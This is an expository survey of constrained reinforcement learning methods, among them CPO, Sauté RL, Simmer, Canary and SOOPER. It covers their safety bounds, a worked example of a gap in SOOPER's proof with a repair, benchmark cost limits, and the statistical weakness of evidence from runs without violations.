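Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, a policy-gradient method for networks with thousands of parameters. CPO only has data from the current policy π, so it must predict the cost of a new policy π′ before running it. For this it uses cost advantages. The cost advantage of an action is the amount by which it raises the expected long-run cost, compared with what π does on average in the same state. The prediction, called the surrogate cost, is

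C(π) + (average cost advantage of the actions of π′)/(1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π visits. Each update then has four steps.

1. The learner runs the current policy and estimates its cost and the advantages.
2. It looks for the parameters with the highest predicted reward whose surrogate cost is within the budget τ and whose policy lies in a trust region around π.
3. It shortens the step until the estimates satisfy both limits.
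4. If no policy in the trust region fits the budget, it takes a step that only lowers the cost.

The trust region contains all policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π is at most a radius D. This divergence measures how much the action probabilities differ. If the device uses fast mode half the time under π, a radius of 0.01 allows that share to change by about 0.07. CPO computes the Lagrange multiplier from scratch in every update, so it avoids the lag that makes primal-dual methods oscillate.

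### What the violation bound allows

The surrogate cost ignores the fact that π′ visits different states from π. Let α be the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the actions of π′ have in any state. Achiam and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, an update from step 2 satisfies

C(π′) ≤ τ + √(2D)·γ·α/(1 − γ)².

The effective horizon appears twice for the same reason as in the simulation lemma.

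With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400α. If α is 0.1, the allowed excess is 140, but no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. Achiam and colleagues used the same radius D with γ = 0.995, which raises the allowed excess to about 5,600α. Their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10.

A smaller radius lowers the limit on the excess both directly and by reducing α, which shrinks when the policy changes less. If α is 0.1 at a radius of 0.01 and falls in proportion to the change in action probabilities, a radius of about 0.00002 would limit the excess to 0.25. Achiam and colleagues chose a fixed trust region because updates guaranteed to satisfy the constraint would be too small to be practical.

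CPO can still work because the bound assumes that every change in the visited states leads to the most harmful ones. At the other extreme, the device has only one state, so the visited states cannot change and the surrogate cost is exact. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows an excess of 99 when the share of fast steps changes by 0.07, but the true excess is zero.

A policy update can meet the cost budget according to the surrogate and still exceed it when the agent runs the policy. Suppose the budget is 2.5, and an accident with a cost of 100 happens only if the agent makes two risky choices in a row, each with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is 1. If an update raises both probabilities to 0.17, the surrogate adds the separate effect of each change (0.07 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.7) and predicts a cost of 2.4. The true cost is 0.17 × 0.17 × 100 = 2.89. The next update starts from the measured cost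 and can correct the error, but only after the agent has run the unsafe policy.

Sampling error weakens the bound further. If the learner underestimates the current cost by 1, the bound rises by 1. An error of 0.01 in the average advantage has the same effect at γ = 0.99, because the surrogate multiplies that error by 100. On a simulated humanoid task, Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 steps per update, which is about 50 full-length episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 10, their average would have a standard error of 1.4, compared with a cost limit of 10.

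To allow for such errors, Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint. They trained a second network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added this probability to the cost. In simulations with three kinds of robot, CPO kept the cost close to its limit, while a primal-dual method repeatedly overshot or undershot it. Most of the plotted results show the tightened cost, not the true one. In a separate test, CPO came close to satisfying the true constraint without tightening, and tightening removed almost all of the excess.

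### Making the remaining budget part of the state

CPO limits only the expected cost. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) instead aim to keep the realised cost of every episode within budget. They add the remaining budget z to the policy's input. The budget starts at τ, and a step with cost c changes it to (z − c)/γ. Once z is negative, a fixed penalty n replaces the normal reward. Any standard learning algorithm can then train the policy, because no separate constraint remains.

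On the device without discounting, z starts at 5 and falls by 1 with each fast step, so the policy can learn to switch to slow mode at zero. Because the penalty depends on the budget left before an action, a ten-step task needs one more check at the end. Otherwise, the agent could use fast mode a sixth time in the last step without a penalty.

With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy never exceeds the budget, provided that some policy can avoid the penalty. Sootla and colleagues also prove that the best achievable values under a finite penalty n approach those under an infinite one as n grows. But with a finite penalty such as n = 200, it can still be worth taking an action that gains 1 and has a slightly less than 0.5 per cent chance of exhausting the budget.

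On a simulated double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical errors. The theorem also describes an optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates. In tests with 100 episodes for each of five training runs, the method kept every episode within budget on a simple pendulum but not on a harder navigation task. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address violations during training.

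A related method, Simmer, does try to reduce them. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start training with a small budget and raise it gradually. In their largest tests, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, equivalent to tightening the final budget by 15, then 10, then 5, then not at all. The algorithms in earlier sections relax their tightening as their confidence intervals narrow, but Simmer has no such intervals. One version follows a planned schedule and corrects it according to the measured cost, and another learns when to raise or lower the budget.

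Over five runs per task, Simmer generally had fewer violations during training than the same algorithm with a fixed budget, and similar rewards. It needed more data because it in effect learned a series of policies. Every case still began with a burst of violations. A lower starting budget made the burst smaller, but the paper gives no way to remove it without further assumptions, and no proof of safety.

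### How benchmarks set the cost limit

Many of these experiments use Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks released in 2019. In its navigation tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals and incurs costs for entering hazard zones or hitting objects. Experimenters choose the limit on these costs in different ways.

Simmer's final limit of 25 applies to the expected total cost per episode. *Sauté RL* set the limit for Safety Gym at 20, the average cost of an unconstrained learner. That learner would already satisfy an expected-cost constraint, so the test measures only whether a method prevents unusually costly episodes. *TRC* (2023) writes the limit as an allowed cost per step divided by 1 − γ, which assumes that costs are spread evenly across steps. A limit of 20 or 25 is therefore hard to interpret without the episode length, the discount factor and the cost of an unconstrained policy.

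*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces Canary, an extension of CPO that allows at most 2 per cent of episodes to exceed the cost limit. Canary uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of exceeding the limit by 1/(1 + z²) when the mean cost is z standard deviations below the limit. A 2 per cent bound therefore requires z to be at least 7. The paper's comparison also includes an unconstrained policy.

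The table gives averages over the second half of training, with 30 runs per method. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task adapted from Safety Gym, and IcyLake is a small grid with slippery tiles. PPO is a standard learner without constraints. CPO constrains the chance of exceeding the limit, and CVaR-CPO constrains the average cost of the worst 2 per cent of episodes.

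| Task and limit | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within 2 per cent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal, 100 | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
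| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary was the safest method on every task, but its reward on PointGoal was only 6 per cent of the unconstrained reward. On that task, CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe runs and a somewhat higher reward. The averages leave out the first half of training, so they do not measure safety during early exploration.

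The results also do not confirm Canary's guarantee. The final policy violated the Cantelli constraint in every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal. The median z was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, which gives bounds of 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. Most of these runs stayed below 2 per cent only because these bounds are loose. Canary's bound on violations during training, like CPO's, contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², so it is infinite in these experiments, which did not discount costs.

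The comparison uses one limit per task, so it does not show how the ranking would change under a tighter or looser limit. Another test on IcyLake varied the permitted share of violations, but only for Canary. The measured share was between a quarter and half of the permitted share.

### Falling back to a prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) returns to the idea of a known safe policy. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious "prior policy" from a simulator or recorded data, then improves on it in the real system.

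1. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state. Their average is the prediction, and their disagreement measures its uncertainty.
2. For any action, the learner estimates the expected cost of taking it and following the prior policy from then on. It adds a penalty λ times the uncertainty at each step.
3. At each real step, the learned policy proposes an action. If the cost so far plus the estimate from step 2 is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.
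4. Between episodes, the learned policy trains inside the model, with a bonus for exploring uncertain situations. A simulated run ends wherever the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn.

Suppose the device's prior policy uses fast mode a tenth of the time, and the learned policy always proposes fast mode. After three fast steps, a fourth would bring the expected total cost to 4 + 6 × 0.1 = 4.6, so the agent takes it. A fifth would bring it to 5 + 5 × 0.1 = 5.5, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over after four fast steps. The expected cost of the episode is 4.6.

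Under the assumptions listed below, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode.

- Random disturbances are Gaussian and have the same size everywhere.
- The user knows how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and a limit B on the norm of the dynamics. This is the kind of limit that Fiedler and colleagues could not derive from realistic engineering knowledge.
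- The true dynamics always lie within β times the model's uncertainty of its prediction, for every state and action.
- The prior policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, it also has no higher expected cost than the best safe policy.

A second result bounds the regret over N episodes by order Γ^3.5·√N, where Γ measures how much the learner can still discover about the dynamics. The bound on the average regret per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics.

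### A gap in the safety proof

The rule in step 3 can fail when outcomes are random, even if the model is perfect. Suppose the budget is 5 and the prior policy has zero cost. A high-reward action has a 40 per cent chance of causing an accident with a cost of 10. Its expected cost is 4, so the rule allows the agent to take it. If no accident happens, the cost so far is zero and the rule allows the action again. With up to two attempts, the expected cost of the episode is 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and with up to ten it is 9.9.

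The rule counts costs already incurred but not risks the agent has already taken. The proof does not account for this because it averages over all outcomes of the previous action, whereas the prior policy takes over only after the bad ones. The problem does not arise if outcomes are deterministic.

One repair is to keep a running total of each action's expected extra cost compared with the prior policy, whether or not the extra cost occurs. The prior policy takes over when the next action would bring the total above the baseline margin. In the example, each attempt adds 4, so the agent may make only one. The expected cost stays within budget because a policy's expected cost equals the prior policy's expected cost plus the expected value of this total. CPO's analysis starts from the same identity. With a learned model, the amounts added would also have to include the model's uncertainty.

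### Proved and tuned settings in SOOPER

| Setting | In the theorems | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | a formula | an adjustable weight |
| Uncertainty | a statistical model with a proved multiplier β | disagreement between neural networks |
| Exploration bonus | a formula | an adjustable weight |
| Prior policy | safe under every plausible model | trained with penalties for uncertainty |
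| Cost | discounted | undiscounted total |

The formula for the penalty is

λ = C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √k)·β/σ,

where k is the number of state dimensions, σ the size of the random disturbances and C a constant at least as large as the highest cost per step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, k = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of every step, although no real step costs more than 1. Wendl and colleagues varied λ on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. Larger values kept the cost within the limit more reliably, and smaller ones gave higher rewards.

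### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in deliberately inaccurate simulators and continued training in accurate ones. They ran five tasks with five random seeds each and measured every policy's average cost over 128 episodes. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as the other methods that did so. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task.

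Two further tests show what the prior policy and the simulated endings contribute. In a navigation task with a smaller goal, learners starting from scratch made little progress in 200 episodes, while SOOPER learned to reach the goal by starting from a policy trained on a larger one. Without the simulated endings, the learner received no signal that the prior policy would take over, and its costs stayed high.

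In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to drive around three tyres to a goal, with a new action chosen 60 times a second. The prior policy came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and the average cost over five runs stayed within the limit throughout training. In a second test, the prior policy was trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the car, and SOOPER again improved the reward without exceeding the cost limit.

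This is good evidence that the method can work on a fast physical system, but it is less informative about the gap in the proof. Wendl and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, and the average cost stayed within the limit. But small disturbances at every step largely cancel over an episode, whereas the rule fails when an action occasionally has a very high cost.

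### What a run without violations leaves open

Five training runs without a violation are weak evidence that the next run will be safe. If each run had a 45 per cent chance of a violation, five safe runs in a row would still occur about 5 per cent of the time. Thirty safe runs in a row would be equally likely if each run had a 9.5 per cent chance of a violation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this chance is at most 1 per cent, an experimenter would need about 300 safe runs, all with the settings fixed in advance.

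Searching for those settings can itself cause violations. Achiam and colleagues tried three values of a parameter that controls how CPO estimates cost advantages. One value made the estimates so inaccurate that CPO took unsafe steps on the more complex robots. The final results use a better value, and the paper does not report how many violations the search caused. On a real robot, trying 20 settings with five runs each would mean 100 training runs before the one that the user reports, some of them with unsafe settings. Tuning in a simulator avoids these violations, but the chosen settings may be unsafe on the real robot if the simulator is inaccurate.

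Calibration, the match between a model's predicted uncertainty and its actual errors, is harder to check. SOOPER's networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same wrong prediction. If the car has only driven on dry ground, they may all predict nearly the same wrong braking distance for a wet floor. Testing on held-out data from dry ground would not reveal the error.

The theorem also assumes that every prediction lies within its stated error. Predictions of rare events are the hardest to calibrate. On EcoAnt, Canary's policies exceeded the limit in about one episode in 500, whereas a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation would put the chance at about one in a billion.
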